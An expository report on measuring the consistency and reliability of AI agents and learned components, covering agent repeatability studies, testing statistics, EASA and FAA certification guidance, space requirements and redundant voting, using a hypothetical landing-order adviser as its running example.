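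Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured steps and results separately. Six language models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer list)

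For the adviser's two runs, that is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Yagubyan's agents averaged 87% on this measure. The details they passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, matched 69% of the time, and the final text was identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

Agents tended to be right more often when they chose the same tools from run to run, completing 90% of tasks correctly in the more consistent half of the results and 61% in the other half. Variation in the details they gave those tools had no clear link with success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That may be true of an email search, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same person, but it would be a risky assumption for an aircraft, where the detail might be an altitude.

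Measured repeatability also depends on what counts as an answer. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) argues that tests of medical agents should compare the order an agent issues as well as the verdict on it. Similarly, two landing orders might both pass while putting aircraft in different places in the queue.

### When a new version gets old cases wrong

A new version can score better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. The regression rate measures this:

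regression rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old adviser is right on 950 of 1,000 traffic pictures and the new one on 960. The new one might have fixed 40 old mistakes and made 30 new ones, a regression rate of 3.2% (30 of 950). Controllers who have learned to trust the adviser in those 30 situations would have no warning that its answers are now wrong.

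Random variation can look like regression. An adviser with an 80% chance of success on every task would show a regression rate of 20% against itself, because a fifth of the cases it got right the first time would go wrong the second. Testers therefore need to run the old version twice to get a baseline. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests over repeated runs to find which tasks have improved or got worse, because pass^k is an average and can hide these changes.

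Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 507 business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five types of business. In banking support, for example, it rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. But the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks, a quarter of the total, while it rose on 291. Some of these changes were luck, but 164 changes in either direction were statistically significant when each task was tested separately, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The chance of at least one success in five attempts hardly changed, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes.

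### Reliability and accuracy in 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, and robustness is whether it copes with faults, reworded instructions and changes of format. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how much harm its failures cause. The paper leaves safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

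Their consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, steps and resources. For outcomes, each task scores

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes in five give 0.36. The score for steps combines a comparison of how often each type of action occurs with a comparison of their order. The resources score falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs.

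The formula for outcomes records only success or failure, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also tends to overstate consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0. The researchers chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate the underlying rate.

The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research, files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, the study used 26 airline customer-service tasks, chosen because other researchers had checked them for errors. The temperature was set to zero where possible. Accuracy rose strongly over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and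 hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled technical faults better than a reworded instruction.

An earlier preprint of the study used a faulty outcome formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, the published version corrects this error and closes three loopholes on GAIA, including online copies of the test and a file that contained the answers. An agent that looks up the answer will be right every time, so leaks like these can inflate consistency as well as accuracy. The newest models on the site are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

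The best outcome score on the site is 0.87. With five runs per task, that means between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results. The least accurate agent, which is right 17% of the time, scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other agents, because it fails so consistently.

The claim that reliability has barely improved depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score and already ranges from 0.84 to 0.99, so it has little room to rise. The four most accurate agents also score 0.81 to 0.87 for outcomes, while all but one of the rest score 0.73 or less. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a much clearer gain on a different task, tracing the causes of software failures. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, cut the share of cases solved in only one or two of three attempts from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share solved at least once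 rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the benefit was in repeatability.

### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. The emergencies included engine failures, fires and landing gear that would not extend. Each model read instruments and set switches while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft. It succeeded at a task only if it met every goal in the aircraft's handbook procedure without breaking a safety rule. The simulator always responded to the same actions in the same way, so any variation came from the model or the server running it.

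Each model tried each task three times. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6%), the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Three runs are too few to reveal all the variation. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task would produce mixed results in only 27% of sets of three runs, and would look perfectly repeatable in the rest.

GPT-5.6-sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its runs and in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks. Gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max succeeded in almost the same share of runs, 59.4% and 58.9%, but Qwen was more repeatable. It succeeded in all three runs on 37 tasks, compared with 31 for Gemini.

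Many failures came from leaving out steps that the model was able to perform. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, the researchers checked whether it had done that step in either of its other two attempts at the task. Ten of the 12 models had done so in more than half of these cases. The researchers also reviewed 557 failed runs by four of the models. The most common problem, found in 54% of those runs, was this kind of inconsistency with no visible reason.

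The models had to recall the procedures without a handbook or checklist, and the temperature was 0.2, which adds a little randomness. A real cockpit assistant would presumably have the checklist and might skip fewer steps. Two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, and failed only on other items.

### Varying one kind of volume at a time

None of these studies shows whether answers change because a system is busy, because its input is long or because it has been running for a long time. To find out, testers hold the case fixed and vary one quantity at a time. The adviser's makers could start with 500 recorded traffic pictures and run each one several times on a quiet, freshly started system, to see how often the answers differ anyway. They could then change one condition:

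- **Load:** send the same pictures while the server is handling 1, 10 or 100 other requests.
- **Input length:** add 10 or 30 pages of irrelevant notices to each picture.
- **Run length:** present each picture as the 100th or 1,000th decision since the restart, leaving the system's notes and corrections in place.

If 1% of answers differ in the baseline and 4% differ under heavy load, load probably accounts for about three percentage points. Without the baseline, the testers would have attributed all four to load. They should then test some combinations of conditions, such as long inputs under heavy load, since a busy server may split long inputs differently from short ones. It also helps to compare the model's internal scores, as the bit-by-bit tests of inference servers do.

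*Beyond pass@1* instead measures pass^k separately for tasks of different durations. This is closer to everyday use, but it can't isolate the effect of duration because long tasks may also be harder in other ways.

A system that passes tests at its heaviest load may still fail at lighter ones. An engineer can load a bridge beyond its normal traffic and infer that it will carry lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this reasoning usually fails for software, which tends to break on particular combinations of events rather than under high stress. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. If a language model's rounding depends on batch size, a batch of seven could flip an answer that a batch of 100 leaves unchanged, so the tests need to include ordinary loads.

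### Tests without a known right answer

Metamorphic tests can check a system even when nobody knows the right answer, such as the best landing order for complicated traffic. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. Listing the same aircraft in a different sequence should not change the landing order. Moving every time in the input forward by an hour should not change it either, if nothing else depends on the time of day. Giving one aircraft less fuel should never move it further back in the queue.

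*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies such relations to the actions of language-model agents. The Princeton tests with reworded instructions and reordered data fields are similar but compare success rates instead of individual answers.

If the relation really holds, a violation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence. For example, an adviser that ignored the traffic and landed aircraft in alphabetical order of call sign would pass the reordering test every time. Several unrelated relations are harder to satisfy by accident, and the fuel test would soon expose this adviser's error.

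Testers also have to choose which cases to run. For conventional avionics software, they can check that the tests exercise every part of the code, but NIST, the US standards agency, notes that such measures don't apply to neural networks. It recommends measuring how many combinations of input values the tests cover.

Suppose the adviser's makers describe each case by five factors: wind, visibility, runway layout, mix of aircraft sizes and lowest fuel state. If each factor has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every pair of values from different factors, and 64 tests can include every combination of three. NIST applies the same idea to sequences of events, which would suit tests of run length.

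Testing combinations of values finds faults that depend on a few factors at once, but only if somebody thought to list those factors. The flight plan that stopped the UK's flight-plan processing system in 2023 used the same code for two different places, and tests of this kind would have caught the fault only if "duplicate code" had been one of the values. Each value also stands for many real cases, so tests can cover every combination of values and still leave most cases untried.

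### How many trials are enough

Suppose the adviser serves many airports and makes 50,000 decisions a day. If its flip rate is one in 10,000, meaning that a rerun under the same stated conditions would change one answer in 10,000, then

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5

so the makers should expect five flips a day. A test of 1,000 cases would probably miss the problem, because it has a 90% chance of finding no flips at all.

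If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

A test with no flips in n trials shows, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials if there are no flips, or about 47,000 in total if there is one. At a rate just below one in 10,000, the adviser could still flip almost five times a day.

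Testing for flips takes fairly little effort because a computer can compare two answers without knowing which is right. But the trials need to be independent and resemble real use. Running one traffic picture 30,000 times tests only that picture. If all the trials run overnight on one quiet server, they may all miss a fault that appears in the evening rush. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic.

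### One failure in a billion hours

Safety targets concern failures that could kill people, so they are far stricter than limits on flips, which may be harmless. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system and 340 years for a thousand.

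Self-driving cars face a similar problem with a much easier target. According to *Certified Control* (2021), they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles at the time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that testing would take too long to confirm the reliability aviation needs. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for one failure. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the common ones turn up early and the rest rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of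 the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that make decisions slowly but can be tested quickly. The expected test time until the first failure is

D = RKt/P

where R is the time each test takes, K is the number of decisions per hour, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted chance of failure. Their table assumes a tenth of a second per test.

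| Decisions | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |

They considered the exception unimportant, since slow systems usually take longer to run each test. The exception looks more useful today. If the adviser made one decision a minute, 1,900 computers could do 1,900 years of work in one year. A language model that took ten seconds per decision would need a hundred times as many. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but warned that the doubt then moves to the test itself. Somebody has to show that the simulated traffic is realistic and that the program marking the answers is right, and an error in either could matter more than the number of trials.

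### Combining tests with other evidence

The usual reply to these calculations is that nobody relies on testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how much depends on what the assessor believes beforehand. If an assessor starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running without one for another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of doing so for another million. A much stronger conclusion requires good reasons from outside the test to think the system is sound.

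Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, explains how close scrutiny of the design and code can supply those reasons. Let q be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and f its chance of failing on each flight hour if it does have one. Then the chance of surviving n hours is

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)^n

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If scrutiny justifies a q of 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of running without failure for the whole life of the fleet. That isn't enough, because one aircraft type in ten would have a fault, so the second term must add to this probability. Rushby notes that even on the most pessimistic assumptions, the second term stays well above zero if the system has already run without failure for more than a tenth of the hours in question.

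A system can therefore enter service in stages. A new aircraft type starts with only a few aircraft, so flight tests can support a claim about its first six months. Experience from those six months then supports a claim about the next six, when more aircraft are flying. Anyone who relies on this method has to be willing to ground the fleet if a failure appears.

The argument is harder to make for a learned component, because it has no detailed requirements or readable design to examine. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests getting the prior confidence from a simple safety subsystem instead, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods and combine that evidence with the road tests.

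The test records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, and which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. A log of the adviser's flips should likewise distinguish a swap between two distant airliners from one that delays an aircraft in an emergency.

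Littlewood and Strigini support putting probabilities on design faults. They argue that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that the achievable figure depends on the system, so there is no fixed limit. They disagree with some engineers who think such probabilities are pointless, and with others who have used the impossibility of testing to one in a billion to defend standards that ask for good practice and no figures. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that a figure is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

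All these methods build confidence in one version of a system. When the adviser's makers retrain it, the record of trials without failure applies to the old version. Salako and Muhammad describe methods for carrying some of that record over to the new version if there is good reason to believe the change was an improvement. For a learned component, a better average score is a weak reason, since in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison the average rose while results got worse on a quarter of the tasks.

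## What aviation and space authorities ask of components that learn

Because testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough for an airliner, aviation authorities also examine how developers build their software. Developers can't trace a learned component's behaviour line by line to its requirements, so EASA instead asks for evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, an approach it calls learning assurance.

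Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W. Developers go down from requirements to data and training, then up through checks on the trained model. They go down again to install the model on the computer that will run it in service, then up through a second round of checks on that computer.

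### Where the component is meant to work

Developers start by defining the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component should work. For the landing-order adviser, this might be 3 to 20 aircraft, winds of up to 40 knots and visibility above 500 metres. The limit for one condition can depend on another, so the adviser might accept a 25-knot crosswind on a dry runway but only 15 knots on a wet one. Software that checked the wind and the runway separately would wrongly accept a 20-knot crosswind on a wet runway.

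The domain can be narrower than the conditions in which the airport operates. A narrower domain makes the evidence easier to gather, but it may leave controllers without the adviser in the worst weather, when they would most want help.

EASA's examples of domain parameters include properties of the equipment, such as camera blur caused by vibration. By the same logic, the adviser's domain could include the number of airports sharing its server and the hours since its last restart. These would be easy to forget because they aren't properties of the air traffic.

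### Whether the data cover the domain

The data must be complete, with examples from every part of the domain, and representative, with examples in the right proportions. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Five factors with four levels each give the adviser 1,024 boxes. Ten years of records at 1,000 decisions a day would average about 3,600 examples per box, but the box for a storm with very low fuel might have none. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness requires several methods and a lot of expert work for each application.

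Filling the empty boxes makes the data less representative. If the adviser's makers add 3,000 simulated emergencies, emergencies become far more common in the data than in real traffic, so overall accuracy on that data no longer predicts accuracy in service. The makers can correct for this by measuring accuracy in each box and weighting the results by how often real traffic falls there.

Developers divide the examples into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions during development, and a test set for the final check. In safety-related work, no example in the test set may appear in the other two. This rule is not enough for the adviser, because two traffic pictures recorded a minute apart are almost the same, and a random split would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set. Keeping all the pictures from one day in the same set would largely prevent this. EASA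 warns that a test set may become invalid once its results have led developers to change the model.

EASA expects developers to show that they can reproduce the training process and every operation on the data. They have to keep the data sets and tools under version control, as they would source code. Without those records, an engineer investigating an old decision might have the right model but be unable to find out what data it was trained on.

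### What a test score guarantees

EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than it did in development. A classic formula that EASA reproduces gives

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln 20) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and ln 20 sets the confidence at 95%. A simple model with a d of 10, trained on 100,000 examples, has a bound of 3.2 percentage points. For a neural network with a d of one million, even 10 million examples give a bound of 55 points, so an accuracy of 97% in training would guarantee only 42% in service. Bringing that down to 3.2 points would take almost 10 billion examples, or more than 26,000 years of records at 1,000 decisions a day. EASA acknowledges that bounds of this kind are often too loose to use for large networks.

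A separate test set gives a far tighter bound, because the developers haven't fitted the model to it. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate in service exceeds the rate on N test cases by less than

√(ln 20 / 2N)

with 95% confidence, however complicated the network is. For 10,000 cases, that is 1.2 percentage points. The cases have to be independent, and service traffic has to resemble them. Even then, 1.2 points is much too coarse to rule out a rare disaster.

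### Stability in training and in use

EASA asks for an analysis of whether the training algorithm is stable when examples change, labels contain errors or training starts from different random values. The adviser's makers could train it ten times from different starting values and measure how often the versions disagree. This gives an idea of how many answers might change after the next retraining, even if every version is equally accurate.

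Developers must also verify that the trained model is stable throughout its domain, including at the edges. They should test realistic disturbances, such as ordinary sensor noise, but applicants decide how much change in the output is acceptable. The landing-order adviser's recommendation has to change at some point as its inputs vary, so its makers could aim to show that it switches only between orders that are nearly equally good, and report how often real traffic produces such close choices.

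Mathematical proof could replace some of this testing. EASA calls such methods promising but says that, so far, they seem limited to local evaluations, meaning the area around a particular input. If each proof covers a tenth of the range of every input, a component with five inputs would need 10⁵ (100,000) proofs to cover its domain, which a computer might manage. The adviser has about 50 inputs when ten aircraft each have five recorded values, so it would need 10⁵⁰ proofs.

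### On the computer that will run it

Developers usually train a network on one kind of computer and run it on another. In between, they freeze its parameters, convert it to another file format and sometimes switch to simpler arithmetic. EASA asks them to identify each change and check its effect on the model's behaviour. They then measure performance and stability again on the version that will enter service, and assess any differences between the computer used for training and the one used for these checks.

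Applicants set a tolerance for differences between the two versions' outputs. The choice matters for a system that ranks options. If the adviser scores two landing orders at 0.5001 and 0.4999, a change of 0.0002 in each score could reverse them. A tolerance on the scores or on average accuracy might allow this, but comparing the recommended orders case by case would catch it.

EASA says that its existing hardware guidance does not account for the complex interference and possibly non-deterministic pipelining of graphics processors, and that these processors will need their own guidance. This gap would affect an adviser built on a language model, because its answers can depend on how a graphics processor groups additions.

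### Monitoring in service

Five of EASA's objectives cover confidence and monitoring. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Objective | What the applicant should build into the system | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the component's output, based on measurements or calculated uncertainty | Shows 82% confidence in a landing order |
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution | Flags a 45-knot wind, or an unusually stormy month |
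| EXP-06 | A monitor that checks whether outputs stay within the component's performance limits | Flags an order that delays one aircraft by an hour |
| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether confidence stays within the specified level | Flags any order with confidence below 70% |
| EXP-08 | Recording of the results from the three monitors above | Saves every flag |

Confidence figures are useful only if they are calibrated, so that orders with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A network can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a case is unlike anything in its training data, so the input monitor has to work independently of the network's confidence.

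A single case can show that an input is out of range, but detecting a change in the distribution of inputs takes many. If the share of stormy cases rises from 5% to 30%, a hundred cases are normally enough to show it. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 1,200. The adviser, at 1,000 decisions a day, handles that many in little more than a day, but a system that makes ten a day could take months.

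EASA will not "at this stage" approve components that continue to learn in service, according to Issue 02 of its concept paper, the source of these objectives. It would therefore reject an adviser that adjusted its parameters after every landing, whatever its test results.

### Buying a trained model

Few makers of a landing-order adviser would train a language model from scratch. EASA's guidance on bought models lets applicants use the supplier's documentation as evidence for most of the training objectives. If the documentation is insufficient, the applicant has to meet those objectives directly, which is probably impossible without the training data.

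EASA also wants applicants to deactivate the functions they don't use in a model they have bought. This makes sense for a vision system that can recognise ships as well as aircraft. In a general language model, the ability to sequence aircraft and the ability to write a poem use the same parameters, so the makers could restrict the output but not remove the unused ability. Issue 02 doesn't yet cover large language models, which EASA groups with hybrid techniques.

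### Which rules bind anyone in December 2026

Very little binding law deals specifically with learned components in aviation. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. EASA (2026) explained that the Act affects aviation through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation, and that authorities must apply it consistently with existing safety rules. EASA can also set special conditions for individual projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that the agency was updating such conditions for large aeroplanes, and that its AI programme manager thought an AI-based traffic detection system might gain approval early in 2026.

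Most of the other documents are guidance, proposals or plans. The latest dates come from EASA, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* and *WG-114*, the page for the AI working group at EUROCAE, the European standards body.

| Document | Type | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
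| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, with EASA's responses still due in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned rules for each area of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Target date 31 December 2026 |
| FAA AI safety roadmap | Plan | Version I |

NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or works with them, so the adviser would fall within it. It sets general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal would apply this framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. An applicant today can therefore see what EASA is likely to ask for, but not the final wording or how it will apply to a particular product.

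Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into the W-shaped process because the component learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, instead of from labelled examples. Its own choices determine which situations it encounters, so developers can't simply check a data set for completeness before training. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and logic, which are much easier to trace to requirements. EASA says some applicants are returning to this older approach because of aviation's safety standards.

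ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint project of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body. As an industry standard, it would bind applicants only if regulators adopted it or accepted it as a way to show compliance. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe a standard that treats a model and its data processing as one unit for assurance. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it leaves out human factors and information security.

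The standard is running late. An earlier version of EUROCAE's page gave a target of December 2025, and the committee later aimed for June 2026. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE expects an analysis in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

### The American approach and a tool already in use

The FAA's machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, says that assurance of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing new methods and doesn't add requirements for applicants. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe. The agency holds the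 designer responsible for meeting the requirements in both cases. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

The FAA's AI-enabled planning tool, SMART, shows why it helps to set acceptance limits before a trial. SMART uses about 200 data streams on weather, flight paths and traffic to predict congestion and suggest routes. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reported that limited use began around Washington on 21 September 2026. According to House Democrats, the FAA expanded it to all 22 en route control centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. When he was asked in Congress on 1 December which benchmarks had shown SMART was ready, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford named none.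 He said that a safety officer was working on the project and that SMART was separate from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart.

That separation limits the harm a bad suggestion could do, although Representative Rick Larsen said aviation unions disputed the FAA's account of how SMART affects controllers. Bedford also described a fast-moving storm that forced 19 flights to divert, and said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route around it. One storm can't show how often the suggestions are right, or whether they stay consistent as traffic grows. Under learning assurance, the FAA would first have defined the tool's domain and required performance, then checked its results against both before expanding its use.

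### What changes in space

NASA's software engineering requirements apply to its own projects, and its software assurance standard sets out the corresponding work for assurance staff. For safety-critical software, NASA requires tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of tests could meet this requirement while leaving nearly all of the learned behaviour unexamined.

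Other NASA requirements apply better to components that learn. Safety-critical software has to detect unintended changes to its memory and recover to a known safe state. Radiation can flip a bit in a neural network's stored parameters. The network would then keep running but give slightly different answers, perhaps without any obvious fault. A spacecraft can detect this by regularly checking the parameters against a checksum and rerunning a few saved cases with known answers.

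Europe's space standards body, ECSS, has published a handbook on machine learning. Like other ECSS handbooks, it offers guidance and does not set requirements. A supplier must still meet the ordinary software requirements in any ECSS standards its contract includes, whatever the handbook recommends for a neural network.

Distance makes monitoring harder. If the landing-order adviser reports that it has left its domain, a controller can take over within seconds. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get from Mars to Earth, and a Mars landing lasts about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere. A lander's monitor has to trigger a safe response on board, because help from Earth would usually arrive after the landing was over.

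Fixing a network by retraining it also becomes slow. A network with 10 million 16-bit parameters contains 160 million bits, which would take about 22 hours to send over a link of 2,000 bits a second. Engineers may therefore prefer to change only a few parameters or switch to a simpler program already on board. For a first visit to a new place, they also have no real data from it, so the completeness of the training set depends largely on the quality of their simulations.

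### How critical a learned component can be

Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers nothing more critical than level C and its air traffic equivalents. The committee says this limits the risk from uncertainties about a new technology. An applicant must assess what could happen if the function fails, and can't use the standard if that assessment puts the software at level A or B.

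The time needed for testing supports a limit at about this point, because testing can make up for weak evidence about the design at level C but not at level B. Level C corresponds to a major failure, which airliner rules allow no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that by testing alone takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or around four months for 100 simulators running day and night. At level B, the rules allow one failure in 10 million hours, and the same simulators would need 34 years.

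Supporters of the limit can also point to the missing link between requirements and a trained model's design, which SAE International and EUROCAE list among the gaps in current certification. Test data usually come from the same records as training data, so an emergency missing from one is probably missing from both. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum on aircraft systems, lists the evidence that developers should produce, from requirements and data to the installed model, but does not specify how much is enough for a given level of criticality. Until somebody sets that amount, a developer working on a level A function can't tell when the work is finished.

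The main argument for going further is that learned components differ enormously. A frozen network is fixed software that engineers can examine as often as they like. Some networks only have to imitate a trusted but slow physics program, which can supply the right answer for any number of new tests. If such a network has just five inputs, proofs might cover its whole input domain. That could be stronger evidence than conventional software usually has, but a blanket limit would apply to the network anyway. EASA also says some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve, so keeping them out of critical functions could also lead to deaths.

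Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different components. A small network with a trusted reference could reasonably qualify for a higher level once its developers have complete proofs and have checked the reference. The landing-order adviser has no such reference and too many inputs to cover with proofs. If its function were more critical than level C, its makers would need to base the critical part of the safety claim on something simpler, such as a verified monitor that can reject a dangerous landing order.

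## Comparing redundant channels and falling back when they disagree

Engineers who can't make a component fully repeatable can still limit the harm from a stray answer. They can run several copies of the component, known as channels, and compare the outputs. They can also use a simple, verified monitor to override the component. Aircraft and spacecraft have used both methods for decades, mostly with conventional software.

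### Exact and approximate voting

The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers, four of which ran the same software during critical parts of a flight. According to Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, NASA chose four so that three could still vote after one failed.

An exact-match vote treats any difference between channels as a fault. It is simple and catches single-bit errors, but healthy channels must match bit for bit, so they need the same software, inputs and order of events. The Shuttle's four main computers achieved this by synchronising repeatedly, which used about 6% of their capacity. Copies of a language model on ordinary servers would often fail such a vote, because processing inputs in different batches would slightly change their scores.

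Voting within a tolerance allows small differences between channels. Suppose three channels report altitudes of 1,000, 1,004 and 1,400 feet. The voter can take the middle value, 1,004, and flag the third channel as faulty. The average, 1,135, would be wrong by more than 100 feet.

The tolerance is hard to choose because a narrow one rejects healthy channels and a wide one accepts faulty ones. Two channels can also agree with a third but not with each other. With a tolerance of 5 feet, a reading of 1,004 feet agrees with both 1,000 and 1,008, but those two disagree because they differ by 8 feet.

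Voting can also steady a single component that sometimes changes its answer. If each run gives the less common of two answers with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three runs gives it with probability

3p² − 2p³

Voting makes rare flips much rarer but does little for near-ties. An answer that appears in 8 of every 1,000 single runs would win about 0.2 in every 1,000 votes. If the split is 55 to 45, the less common answer still wins 42.5% of the votes.

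### When healthy channels choose different actions

Suppose the landing-order adviser runs on three computers, each with its own estimate of how much fuel one aircraft will have left when it lands. The adviser's rule is that an aircraft with less than 30 minutes of fuel goes first.

| Channel | Estimated fuel (minutes) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30.1 | Keep its place |
| B | 30.0 | Keep its place |
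| C | 29.9 | Move it to the front |

The estimates agree to within 12 seconds, and all three computers are working properly. An exact vote on the actions would still mark C as faulty. If the system then disconnected C, the next close case could split A and B, leaving no majority. A tolerance on the actions would not help, because no action is halfway between first and fourth in the queue.

The usual remedy is to vote before applying the rule. The channels exchange estimates and each applies the rule to the middle value, 30.0, so all three keep the aircraft in its place. This adds delay and communication, and it works only if every channel receives the same numbers. Suppose A estimates 30.2 and B 29.8, while a faulty C sends 31 to A and 29 to B. A's middle value is 30.2 and B's is 29.8, so the two healthy channels still choose different actions. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that,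 without a way to authenticate messages, it takes at least four channels to tolerate one that fails this way.

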